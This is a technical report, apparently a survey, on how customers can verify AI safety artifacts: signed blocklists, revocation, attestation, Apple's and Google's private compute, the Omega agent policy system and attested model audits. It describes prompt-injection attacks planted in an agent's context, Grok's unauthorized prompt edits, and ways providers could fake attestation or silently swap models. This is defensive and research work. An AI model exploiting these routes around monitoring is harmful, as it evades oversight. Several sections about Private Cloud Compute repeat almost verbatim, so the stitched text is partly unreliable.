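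Anyone who tracks a company's web pages has only the copies they saved of what its server sent them, and can miss a text that was online for two days. If the company disputes a saved copy, the public has to decide whom to believe. If the company signed every version and registered it in a log with independent witnesses, it could not later deny having published a version or remove it from the record unnoticed. A regulator, a customer and the Midas Project could each confirm that they were reading the same text.

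A transparency log can show that a paragraph disappeared between two versions of a file, but a person still has to work out whether the change weakened a promise and whether the company was keeping that promise in the first place. The Midas Project's work would resemble that of a log monitor, with better evidence.

Companies also have little reason to log their safety frameworks voluntarily. Certificate authorities log their certificates largely because browsers reject those without timestamps from a log, as Laurie and colleagues intended. A laboratory that doesn't log its framework faces no comparable penalty unless customers or regulators start to insist on logging.

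## Whether the file is current and complete: updates, revocation and blocklists

A transparency log keeps every version of a file, so version 41 of a blocklist still has a valid inclusion proof after the provider publishes version 42. A harness that checks only that proof and the signature will accept version 41.

A file is fresh if it is the latest version its publisher has issued, and complete if it contains everything that belongs in it. The latest version of a blocklist can still omit a malicious domain. Completeness is harder to check than freshness because an outdated file can be compared with a newer version, but there is no record of a domain that nobody has ever listed.

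### Rollback, freezing and mixed versions

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for delivering software updates securely. Work on it began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF works the same way whatever the files contain, so it could deliver a blocklist as easily as a program.

The paper describes several ways to misuse files that the publisher really signed. In a rollback, the server gives version 41 to a harness that has already seen version 42. In a freeze, the server keeps offering version 41 to a harness that already has it, so the harness never receives version 42 and cannot distinguish the freeze from a week in which the provider had nothing to add.

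A server can also send a new version of one file with an old version of another. Suppose the provider moves its rule about file-sharing sites from the policy file to the blocklist and publishes new versions of both. A harness that receives the new policy with the old blocklist has no rule about file-sharing sites, although both files are genuine.

### The four roles of The Update Framework

*Security*, an overview of the design of The Update Framework (TUF), includes the principle that "Trust should expire if it is not renewed." Every signed record in TUF therefore has an expiry date, as well as a version number. Four roles, each with its own keys, sign different records.

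| Role | What it signs | What the record is for |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that each role may use | Replacing lost or stolen keys |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file on offer | Detecting substituted files |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets record | Detecting mixed versions |
| Timestamp | The hash and version of the current snapshot, with a short expiry date | Detecting a freeze |

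A role can require signatures from several keys, such as three out of five, so that someone who steals one key cannot sign anything the harness will accept. A harness using TUF would fetch version 42 as follows.

1. It notes the time, so that no record expires halfway through the check.
2. It fetches any newer root records, one version at a time. Each needs enough signatures from the keys in the previous root record and from the keys it lists itself.
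3. It fetches the timestamp, and rejects it if it has expired or has a lower version number than the last one.
4. It fetches the snapshot and compares it with the hash in the timestamp. It rejects the snapshot if any targets record has gone back to a lower version or disappeared.
5. It checks the targets record against the snapshot and finds the blocklist's hash there.
6. It downloads the blocklist, compares the hash, and only then passes the file to the rest of the program.

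Once a harness has received version 42, it will reject version 41, because the records that list version 41 have lower numbers. Before then, it can still accept version 41 until the timestamp expires. If the provider signs timestamps that last 24 hours, the harness will detect within a day that it has stopped getting updates, though it can't determine whether the cause is an attack or a broken server.

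The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to be online for a program to sign with it automatically. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this as one reason for separating the timestamp from the snapshot, whose keys can stay offline. As Nesbitt explains, a thief with the timestamp key can't add a file or change a hash. But the thief can keep signing new timestamps for the same old snapshot, and the freeze can then last until the snapshot or the targets record expires. Nesbitt is therefore too optimistic in expecting freezes to end when the timestamp expires.

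An attacker who gets more keys can also raise the version numbers so high that genuine updates look like rollbacks. To recover, the publisher replaces the stolen keys through the root role. The harness then deletes its saved timestamp and snapshot, which resets its version count.

Rollback protection requires the harness to keep a record of the versions it has received. If it starts every task on a machine with no saved data, it will accept version 41 as long as the old records remain valid. Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026), a proposed design for distributing agents' policies, addresses this by letting the customer set a minimum version in advance. Expiry checks also depend on the machine's clock, and The Update Framework still lists wrong clocks as an open question.

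TUF protects against a hostile server but not against hostile keyholders. A provider that holds all the keys can sign a version 43 of the blocklist that omits a domain, and TUF will deliver it as the newest version. The provider can also sign different sets of records for two customers, who would still need a transparency log to discover the difference.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes regular re-signing as by far the most controversial part of the design, aimed at a "pretty narrow threat model". That criticism is fair for a program that changes twice a year, but a freeze does much more harm to a blocklist of malicious domains, because attackers can keep moving to new domains.

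### Revoked certificates

Web browsers have to keep a very large blocklist of revoked certificates up to date. A certificate authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, for example because someone stole the private key or the authority issued the certificate by mistake. In 2025 a certificate could last up to 398 days, so a browser that didn't check for revocation might have trusted a thief's website for over a year.

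For a long time, browsers had two poor ways to check whether a certificate had been revoked. They could download the authorities' signed lists of revoked certificates, which now total about 300 MB, or they could use a system called OCSP to ask the authority about each certificate as they encountered it. OCSP requests revealed to the authority which website the user was about to visit, and because the requests were usually unencrypted, anyone watching the network could see this too.

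Chrome instead uses a small selection, which Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) puts at 35,000 of four million revocations, or about 1%. Google doesn't publish exactly how it chooses them, but in 2024 it began including the most urgent cases, those where the certificate's authority gave a compromised key as the reason. Mozilla objects that authorities give no reason for about half of all revocations, and that some of those probably involve security problems the owner preferred not to mention. If so, a list selected by stated reason will miss some urgent cases.

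In *CRLite* (2017), Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues proposed that browsers download all revocations in compressed form and check them locally. Firefox has used an improved version of this system for all desktop users since Firefox 137, without revealing to anyone else which certificates it looks up. It downloads a 4 MB file every 45 days and small updates every 12 hours, an average of 300 kB a day.

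### How four million entries fit into a few megabytes

The compression depends on knowing in advance which certificates a browser might check. Mozilla gets nearly all of them from the Certificate Transparency logs. Let n be the number of known certificates and r the number that are revoked.

Mozilla first builds a filter, a compact table that answers "yes" for every revoked certificate but also, by mistake, for a fraction 1/2^k of the others. It then runs every known certificate through the filter and collects all those that get a "yes". For each of these it stores roughly one more bit, which separates the revoked certificates from the mistakes. Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, gives the expected size in bits, with an overhead of about 2% in Mozilla's version:

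1.02 × (rk + r + (n − r)/2^k)

A larger k makes the filter bigger but leaves fewer mistakes to correct. The best choice is about the base-2 logarithm of (n − r)/r, rounded down. On October 31, 2024, Mozilla knew of 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones, so k was 6 and the formula gives a size of roughly 9.5 MB. The actual file was 7.0 MB because Schanck builds a separate table for each authority. Some authorities revoke far more often than others, and a separate table can take advantage of each authority's rate.

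More frequent updates take more bandwidth. Schanck estimates 493 kB a day for updates every six hours, and 150 kB a day for updates every two days with less frequent full downloads. A sudden wave of revocations would take even more, so the list would be slowest to download when it was most needed. A hypothetical authority with 180 million certificates would add 0.29 MB to the file if it had revoked 0.1% of them, but 25.4 MB if it suddenly revoked half.

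### What a complete list is complete against

CRLite covers all the revocations that certificate authorities have disclosed, but if an authority should have revoked a certificate and hasn't, Firefox can't detect that. Schanck found that CRLite handled 93% of checks among users of Firefox Nightly, the browser's test version. Another 5% involved certificates outside its data, probably new ones and ones from private authorities, and the remaining 2% came from users who had not downloaded the data.

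Users also have to trust Mozilla not to leave entries out. Larisch and colleagues planned a public audit log of about 200 GB, containing the authorities' signed lists and the other inputs, so that anyone could rebuild the filter and compare it with the published one. If two users received different filters with the same timestamp, at least one had to be wrong, and anyone could use the log to find out which. Neither Mozilla nor Schanck describes such a log in the deployed system. Mozilla does publish the software that builds the filters, and the main inputs are public, so an outsider could at least attempt the comparison.

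Certificate authorities sign lists of the certificates they have revoked, but no single body decides which domains are malicious, so a provider's blocklist can't be checked against an authoritative list. An auditor who suspects that the provider left out a business partner's domain can only argue that it should have been included.

CRLite's compression would also work less well for domains. Its second step corrects the filter's mistakes only for items the list's maker knew about, and nobody has a full list of the web addresses an agent might visit. With k equal to 6, about one unknown address in 64 would match the first filter by accident, and the second step could not reliably correct the error.

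A missing blocklist entry is less dangerous if the harness doesn't treat every unlisted domain as safe. OpenAI's own Codex policy requires approval for unfamiliar domains, so the agent asks before visiting a domain that the blocklist omits. With a list of allowed domains, a missing entry blocks a harmless website, and somebody usually notices because the agent can't finish its work.

### Looking up a secret list

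Keeping a blocklist secret from attackers can reduce the customer's privacy. If the list stays on the provider's server, the harness has to send the server information about each address it checks, and the addresses may reveal what the customer is working on.

Google's Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites, reduces this problem with hash prefixes. In its traditional form, the browser stores only the first few bytes of the hash of each listed address. When the user visits an address, the browser hashes it and looks for a matching prefix. Most addresses have no match, so the browser sends Google nothing. If there is a match, the browser asks Google for all the full hashes that start with that prefix and checks for an exact match itself.

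Google therefore learns a prefix that many possible addresses share, not the address itself. The user still has to trust Google to choose the entries well and to send everyone the same ones. Outsiders can't easily work out the listed addresses from the prefixes, which helps keep the list secret but makes it harder to audit.

Google's *Private Set Membership* describes a method that hides more. Google hashes its items with a secret key, and the user's device disguises each query with a secret key of its own. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) uses a well-known calculation of this type:

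1. To look up an item x, the device picks a random secret number a and sends H(x)^a.
2. The server raises this to the power of its own secret number b and returns H(x)^(ab).
3. The device cancels a, which leaves H(x)^b.
4. The device looks for that value in a database of listed items, which the server has already raised to the power b.

The powers are taken in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly recover the secret numbers. The server never sees H(x), and the device can't test other items without the server's help. The server still has to limit how many queries each device makes, or somebody could reconstruct much of the list by trying millions of likely addresses. The design also includes a Merkle tree. Auditors can collect its checkpoints from witnesses or a public blockchain.

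These calculations protect the query and the list, but they don't show whether the list has the right entries, and hiding the entries makes that harder to judge.

### Proving something about a list nobody can read

The dispute over scanning for images of child sexual abuse produced some of the most careful work on this problem. Services can detect known images by comparing users' files with a secret set of perceptual hashes. Unlike the cryptographic hashes in the rest of this report, perceptual hashes are designed to stay the same or similar when someone resizes or slightly edits an image. A 2021 proposal to do this for Apple's iCloud Photos drew widespread criticism over security, privacy and free expression. Users could not see the set, so they could not rule out that it contained lawful material.

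In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) developed three ways to give the public some evidence about a hash set without revealing it.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Certification by outside groups | The named groups approved this set | The groups' judgement and independence |
| Proof of non-membership | One particular lawful item is not in the set | Every item nobody asked about |
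| Delayed notification | A user eventually learns of a false match | What happens before the notice arrives |

Similar evidence could be useful for a secret domain blocklist. A business could learn that its own website was not on the list, and a customer could learn that an outside group had approved the list. But two of the three methods protect against wrongly included entries, which were the main fear about image scanning. An agent's user also has to worry about missing entries. Only the outside groups could help with those, and only if they looked for them. Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the hash set or the software that uses it.

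### Stopping or carrying on

A harness will eventually fail to get a fresh blocklist. It can then fail closed, or fail open and continue without the check.

Browsers traditionally failed open, meaning they accepted a certificate if they couldn't find out whether the authority had revoked it. When Larisch and colleagues surveyed browsers in 2017, every modern one they knew of did this. Browser makers argued that refusing would break too many connections, since the authorities' servers were sometimes down. But an attacker who controls a café's wireless network can block the revocation check as easily as intercept the traffic, so failing open gives little protection against the people the check is meant to stop.

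The standard example of the risk in the opposite choice comes from Mozilla. Firefox's check on add-ons depended on somebody renewing a certificate used in signing them. In May 2019 that certificate expired, and Firefox disabled add-ons that it could no longer verify, although nobody had tampered with them. Some were privacy and security tools, so the strict check left their users less protected.

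TUF's expiry dates carry the same risk, because a harness can't tell a provider that forgot to sign a new timestamp from an attacker who is freezing updates. If timestamps last 24 hours and the signing service is down for 30, every harness that fails closed will stop for at least six hours. Timestamps that last a week would survive the outage, but would also let an attacker hide a new blocklist entry for up to that long. TUF leaves it to the program that uses it to decide how to respond to an expired timestamp.

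The case for failing closed is stronger for agents than for people, because an agent can visit hundreds of addresses with nobody watching. One argument for availability is that developers who lose a day's work to an expired timestamp are likely to look for a way to turn the check off, which would leave them with no protection at all.

*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* prioritizes availability, so the device should treat content as harmless if a verification step fails. This prevents an unverified list from blocking lawful content, which is a sensible priority on a personal phone. In an agent's harness, the same rule would let anyone who could make the check fail switch off the blocklist.

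The choice is less stark if the harness already has a recent copy. Yesterday's blocklist still covers nearly everything it did then, so using it for a limited time is much safer than having no list. Larisch and colleagues relied on this when they designed CRLite to download revocations ahead of time. A browser that fetched the day's data at home can refuse revoked certificates in the café, even if the attacker there blocks every request for new data.

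Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple records the measurements of all code that runs on the servers in a public transparency log, and that a user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log. A server running unlogged software therefore couldn't read the request.

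Apple also promises to publish the software itself so that researchers can compare it with the log. It provides tools for running a copy on a Mac and pays for reports of flaws. But it gives itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a device may use a release that nobody outside Apple has inspected. As with other logs, the protection comes partly from the risk that misconduct will be discovered later.

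The design also makes it hard to treat one user differently from the rest. An outside company relays each request to hide the user's internet address, and the system that assigns servers receives nothing that identifies the user, so an attacker who had taken over one server couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to it. This addresses a problem similar to a log's split view, in which one customer gets the doctored version and the auditor gets the ordinary one.

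PCC is a partial precedent for safety artifacts because Apple's guarantees concern what happens to the user's data. The model files on each server have the same protection against tampering as the code, but Apple does not give users proof that a particular model card describes the model that answered them. The program that makes the comparison is also part of Apple's own operating system, though researchers can inspect it too.

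In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres to run larger models it had developed with Google. These servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that devices will still accept only software that Apple has approved, and that any component that could leak user data must have its attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors. This would protect customers from one dishonest chip maker, but not from two working together.

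The companies described the project's status differently. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google, said the platform "meets" Apple's goals for security and transparency. Apple said the protections would be phased in during a summer preview. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the preview was still expanding and that Apple planned an updated security guide for later in the year.

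## Whether the file describes the system that is running

A harness can have the newest model card, correctly signed and identical to everyone else's, while a different model answers its requests. Binding is the link between a file and the system it describes, such as between a card and the model that answers, or between a policy and the agent that is supposed to follow it. Hashes, signatures and logs identify files, but they don't show what is running on the provider's machines.

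### Models on disk and models behind an interface

Binding the card to the running model is easiest with open weights, which are model files that anyone can download. A customer who downloads IBM's Granite 4.0 can check the signature on the folder that contains both the weights and the card, then run those same files. The remaining risk is an error in the customer's own software, such as loading a different copy from the one it checked.

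Most agents use a model that runs on the provider's server. The harness sends text to the server and gets text back, so the customer has no weights to hash. The reply may include the model's name, but the provider's software fills that in. If the provider switched to a cheaper model, or compressed the model to save memory, the reply could look the same.

If the provider claims to serve an open model, an outsider can still test the claim statistically by running a reference copy, giving both systems the same prompts and comparing how often each answer comes up. Suppose the reference copy answers "yes" to one prompt 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute 50%. In a sample of n answers, the share of "yes" answers typically varies by chance by about √(0.6 × 0.4/n). With 100 answers that is about 5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap is just large enough to notice.

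If the provider uses the substitute for only one request in ten, the average gap shrinks to 1 point, and the auditor needs about 10,000 answers to detect it as clearly. Using many different prompts helps, but small gaps still take many answers to detect. Such a test should catch a provider that replaces a large model with a very different one for everybody, but it can easily miss a slight or occasional change. A difference can also have an innocent cause, such as a different randomness setting or a hidden system prompt. For a closed model, the auditor has no reference copy and can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

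### Grok's published prompts

A system prompt is the text that a provider places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave, and it works as a policy file written in ordinary language. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide". xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt by somebody who had got around the company's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI then promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change.

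Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said an update to "an upstream code path" had mistakenly added a set of old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The instructions were live for 16 hours. One of the lines xAI blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

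The programmer Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line does not appear in the history of the published prompts. This could happen without anyone falsifying the file. If xAI's account is right, another part of its system supplied instructions missing from the published file. Readers had assumed that the file contained every instruction that reached the model.

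Publishing the file still has some value because GitHub shows each change to it. When xAI added an instruction that month for Grok to answer from its own "independent analysis", Willison could link to the exact edit. Readers can check what xAI published and how the text has changed since, but not whether xAI's servers used that text, whether they added to it, or whether the file was up to date. Willison also criticises xAI for updating the repository by hand and suggests automating it, which would reduce delays but still leave readers relying on xAI to publish every source of instructions. A signature or a transparency log wouldn't have let readers check these things either, because the file did come from xAI.

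Asking the model for its prompt is not a dependable check either. Willison's post began with a user's report that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its prompt. Willison then added that the apparent refusal might be a display fault. He later added that a prompt another user had extracted might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model could have found by searching.

### Remote attestation, step by step

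A customer needs evidence from the machine itself to link a file to a running system. Some processors can provide this evidence through a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner, for example by encrypting the program's memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates the company that runs the chip (such as a cloud provider) from the company that secures it (such as Intel) and from the customer who controls the data.

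Remote attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which program is running there. Details vary between manufacturers, but a typical check goes like this:

1. As the program loads, the processor computes its hash, known as the measurement. On a large system, the first component then measures the next one before starting it, and so on.
2. The customer's harness sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
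3. The program creates a key pair. The processor puts the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the new public key into a report, and signs the report with a private key that only the hardware should have.
4. The harness checks the signature, using certificates that lead back to the chip maker. The nonce shows that the report is new and not a recording of an old one.
5. The harness compares the measurement with the published value for the software it expects.
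6. If they match, the harness uses the new public key to encrypt its request so that only the attested program can read it. The provider therefore can't pass the check on one machine and then handle the request on another.

The comparison in step 5 is much more useful if outsiders have inspected the software behind the published value. If the software is secret, a match shows only that the provider is running the same unknown program as before.

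An attestation covers only what the system measured. If a program fetches its system prompt from a database after it starts, the operator can change the prompt without changing the measurement. Attestation would have exposed Grok's extra instructions only if the measurements had included every component that could add them.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple applies this principle in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a large AI service announced in 2024 that handles requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple keeps a public transparency log of the measurements of all the code that runs on the servers. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log, so a server running unlogged software couldn't read the request.

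Apple also promised to publish the software so that researchers could compare it with the log, to release tools for running a copy on a Mac, and to pay for reports of flaws. But its own deadline for publishing the software is 90 days after a release enters the log, so a device may use a release that nobody outside Apple has inspected. As with other logs, the protection comes partly from the risk that somebody will find a problem later.

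The design also makes it hard to treat one user differently, a problem similar to a log's split view. An outside company relays each request to hide the user's internet address, and the system that assigns servers receives nothing that identifies the user. An attacker who had taken over one server would therefore struggle to steer a chosen person's requests to it.

PCC is a partial precedent for safety artifacts. Apple's guarantees cover what happens to the user's data. The model files on each server have the same protection against tampering as the code, but Apple does not guarantee that a particular model card describes the model that answered. The program that makes the comparison is also part of Apple's operating system, though researchers can inspect that too.

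In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks. These servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that devices will still accept only software Apple has approved, and that where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation has roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. A dishonest chip maker should then be unable to fake the attestation alone.

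Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google, said the platform "meets" Apple's goals for security and transparency, but Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the preview was still expanding and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs a similar service, Private AI Compute, for Pixel devices. In 2025 it hired the security company NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. Their public summary, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), shows that much depends on who does the comparing.

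In Apple's system, the user's device compares the measurement with the log. In the version of Google's system that NCC Group reviewed, a central Google server called Borg Prime did this check instead of the phone. The phone encrypted its request with a public key built into its software. A Google key store held the matching private key and would use it only for a server that had a token from Borg Prime. Borg Prime issued the token after checking the server's attestation.

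Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue employee, and that user data is at risk of exposure only if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google published hashes of its server software in a public ledger before running the software, but in November 2025 it was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. The system offers much less assurance to an auditor who doubts the provider itself than to one who is worried about a dishonest employee.

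After the service's model answers, a separate group of servers checks the answer against Google's policies. These servers also run in trusted execution environments, so the same technique that identifies a privacy component can identify a safety filter, though it can't show whether the filter works.

### An agent's registered hash

An agent's prompts, tools and policies can also change. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a check for companies that run many agents. When a company registers an agent, a control program outside the agent stores a hash of the agent's definition. At the start of each task, the control program hashes the definition again and treats any difference as a violation. A legitimate change, such as a revised prompt or a new tool, requires a new registration, which retires the old hash.

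This binds the approved definition to the agent that starts the task, without special hardware. It suits a company that controls its own machines and worries about unnoticed edits. But if the definition identifies a hosted model only by name, the hash stays the same even when the provider changes the model.

The check also happens only at the start. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can run code might rewrite its own prompt or create new tools during a task, and they leave this problem open. Their work is conceptual and includes no experiments.

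### Omega: enforcing the policy in protected memory

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system from the Technical University of Munich and the University of Lisbon that binds more of the parts together. Omega is designed for customers who rent machines from a cloud company they don't fully trust. It runs the agents, the model and a policy checker inside a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment large enough to hold a whole operating system. An attested graphics chip does the model's calculations.

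The policy is a short list of conditions. In one example, a financial agent may call only a tool named `market_data` and delegate work only to one specific analyst agent. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool or contact another agent, the policy checker reads the message and either forwards it or returns an error. The checker runs outside the agent, in a more privileged part of the machine, so the agent can't alter or bypass it.

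When the task ends, the customer gets the result with an attestation report that covers the model, the agent's policy, the customer's own policy, the input, the result and a nonce. The report links the answer to the policy and model that produced it, a connection that readers of Grok's prompts lacked. Omega also returns a tamper-evident record of the agent's actions, similar to a decision receipt.

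Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that when a customer accepts a report, the result came from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works.

They also measured what the protection costs:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| One policy check | 39.8 milliseconds, under 2.5% of the time for a model request |
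| Speed against ordinary virtual machines | 7% slower on average |
| Speed against containers, a lighter form of isolation | 36% slower on average |
| Speed against a separate confidential machine for each agent | 5% to 20% faster per turn |
| Attesting the platform, the model and the agent | 8.3, 15.6 and 1.6 seconds, mostly avoidable on later requests |
| Attesting one input and its result | About 0.2 seconds |

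The speed comparisons leave out the time Omega spends computing measurements. But the policy check itself takes little time, and much of the slowdown comes from running the graphics chip in its protected mode.

In a security test, the researchers planted malicious instructions in an agent's context to make it leak data, buy an item twice or misuse its tools in other ways. About 98% of these attacks worked without a policy and none worked with one. The result is limited because the researchers wrote each policy with the attack in mind, and one of the five kinds of attack fails only if the user refuses Omega's request for permission. Blocking the attacks also only partly restored the agent's accuracy. With the policy, the best of three models made the correct tool call 81% of the time under attack, compared with 71.2% without the policy and 99% when there was no attack.

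The tested prototype also had no hardware barrier between the agents and the policy checker, and no trusted boot to measure each component as it starts. The researchers estimated that the barrier would add at most 0.03% to the running time, but they have not yet shown the complete design working.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Omega's design does not cover attackers who can tamper with the hardware. That exclusion matters because in 2025 researchers published three attacks that require physical access to the server: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that the first two worked only on machines with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail worked with the current type and so affected the newest protections from Intel and AMD. The equipment for TEE.fail cost under $1,000.

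TEE.fail seriously weakens binding because it can expose the private keys that sign attestation reports. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they extracted some of these keys from fully updated machines with trusted status. Anyone with such a key can sign a report that names one program while running another. The researchers also defeated NVIDIA's attestation for graphics chips, which depends on the processor's, and could run AI workloads without any protection. A provider could use this attack to show a customer a valid report for a strict policy while running the agent under a lax one.

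The attacks broke the assumption that whoever has physical access to the server will not tamper with its hardware. That assumption is awkward for a customer trying to avoid relying on the provider, since the provider or its cloud company has that access. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers behind one of the earlier attacks thought that rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians or police might use such a method, or that somebody might tamper with memory modules before delivery.

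The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a response to another physical attack, says that the company plans no fix for the same reason. That is a fair description of what they sold. An attestation from these chips is therefore good evidence that a remote hacker or a curious administrator hasn't tampered with the system, but much weaker evidence that somebody who can open the server hasn't.

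Apple, by contrast, assumes in its plans for PCC that a sophisticated attacker may get physical access to a server. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacture, seals the case with a tamper switch and checks the machine again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. For Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), the accountancy firm Ernst & Young examined the company's claims about how it prepares these servers. These measures make secret tampering harder, but they rely on inspections and staff procedures, which a customer can't check by calculation.

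The PCC servers at Google use Intel's and NVIDIA's protections, the kind that TEE.fail defeated. Apple says it does not rely on those alone, and it keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet. The ledger would help expose a server that didn't belong in the fleet, but it would be less useful against somebody who modified a listed one.

### Trusting the chip maker

Even without a physical attack, a customer who relies on attestation has to trust the company that made the chip. That company controls the keys at the start of the certificate chain, and it could design a chip that signs false reports or leaks data. Anderson and colleagues consider some trust in the hardware's maker unavoidable for now. In theory, a provider could compute on encrypted data, so that the hardware never had access to the user's unencrypted text. But those methods work only for simple tasks today,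 and running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

How much this matters depends on who makes the chip. A customer who distrusts an AI company may be content to rely on Intel, which has no obvious interest in which policy an agent follows. But Google designs the chips that run its models in Private AI Compute, and Apple designs those in its own PCC servers, so a customer who wants to check either provider has to trust the same company as the chip maker. Apple's use of two independent vendors at Google's data centres addresses this objection better than anything in its original design.

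An ordinary attestation does not show where a machine is, so a report from a guarded data centre looks the same as one from a server in a garage. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second signed statement, from the data centre's operator, that ties the program to a known site. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, which presents the same protocol, adds that Intel has announced its own scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, to address physical attacks.

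The argument for trusting the data centre's operator is that a cloud company caught tampering with its customers' servers would lose business. This is reasonable when an AI provider rents its machines from a cloud company with a reputation to protect. If the provider owns the data centre, the customer has to rely on a statement about the site from the same company it wanted to check.

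## Whether a signed model card or evaluation result is true

A signature on a model card shows who claimed a score, but not whether the score is accurate. The card can be unaltered, current and matched to the running model, and still contain a score that nobody obtained.

### What a signature on a false score is worth

Suppose a provider signs a model card claiming that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and an auditor later measures 80%. The provider can't deny making the claim or quietly lower the figure, because the auditor has the signed original. A regulator, or a customer with a contract, can use it as evidence of what the provider claimed. A provider that expects this has a good reason to check its figures before signing.

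To check a signed evaluation result, an auditor has to be able to repeat the test, so the signed file has to describe the test precisely enough. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, measured 58.9% for the open model Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They attribute the gap between this and a published score of 66.7% to prompting, because the published score came from prompts with five worked examples and theirs had none. Neither figure is false, but if a signed card gave only the number, an auditor couldn't tell a lie from a difference in method.

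### Scores from an outside certifier

A reader who doubts the publisher can look for a score that somebody else measured and signed. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Hugging Face tool that provided this. A publisher sent its model to a certifier, such as Hugging Face, which computed the scores and signed a card with the results. Readers then had to trust the certifier's honesty and competence instead of the publisher's.

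Hugging Face's current format for results doesn't require such a certificate, and its "verified" mark identifies only the submitter. Readers therefore can't assume that an outsider ran the test behind a result.

A certifier can sign only what it can compute. As Duddu and colleagues point out, that rules out claims about how the provider trained the model or about training data it can't disclose. Closed models are even harder to certify, because the provider would have to hand over its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to keep benchmark questions private. The evaluator could send its questions to the provider's server instead, but the provider would then see them and might train on them, deliberately or by accident.

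### Running the test inside secure hardware

Duddu and colleagues built Laminator, a system that produces parts of a model card, such as an accuracy score, inside a trusted execution environment. It uses the hardware's signed report of which program ran.

1. A short Python program starts inside the environment, and the processor records its hash.
2. The program hashes the model and the test data as it reads them.
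3. It runs the model on all N test items and computes the accuracy, A = (number correct) / N.
4. The hardware signs A together with the hash of the model and the hash of the test data.
5. The reader's software checks the signature and looks up the program's hash in a list of approved programs, which states what each one may claim. If everything matches, it adds the score to the card.

The hash of the test data doesn't show whether the test was a respected benchmark or ten easy questions. An organisation that readers trust has to certify which dataset the hash belongs to.

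The models in the experiments had between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters (weights). Hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test. For the largest model, an image classifier, they added 1.27 seconds to a 22-minute test. These figures leave out any slowdown from the secure hardware itself, because the researchers compared them with the same test already running inside it. Attesting a single answer added about 30 milliseconds to a prediction that took the smallest model 0.75 milliseconds. Having the hardware attest a key once, then signing each answer with that key, reduced the extra time to 0.88 milliseconds.

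Schnabl and colleagues used secure hardware to run safety tests on a language model while the provider kept its weights secret and the auditor kept its questions secret.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the test data.
2. The provider and the auditor each use remote attestation to check a fresh trusted execution environment. The provider then sends it the model and the auditor sends it the test, both encrypted for that environment alone.
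3. The environment runs the test and produces a single overall result.
4. The hardware signs the result together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. The signed report goes into a transparency log.
5. When a customer later uses the model, another environment loads it, compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a report that links it to the audited model and its score.

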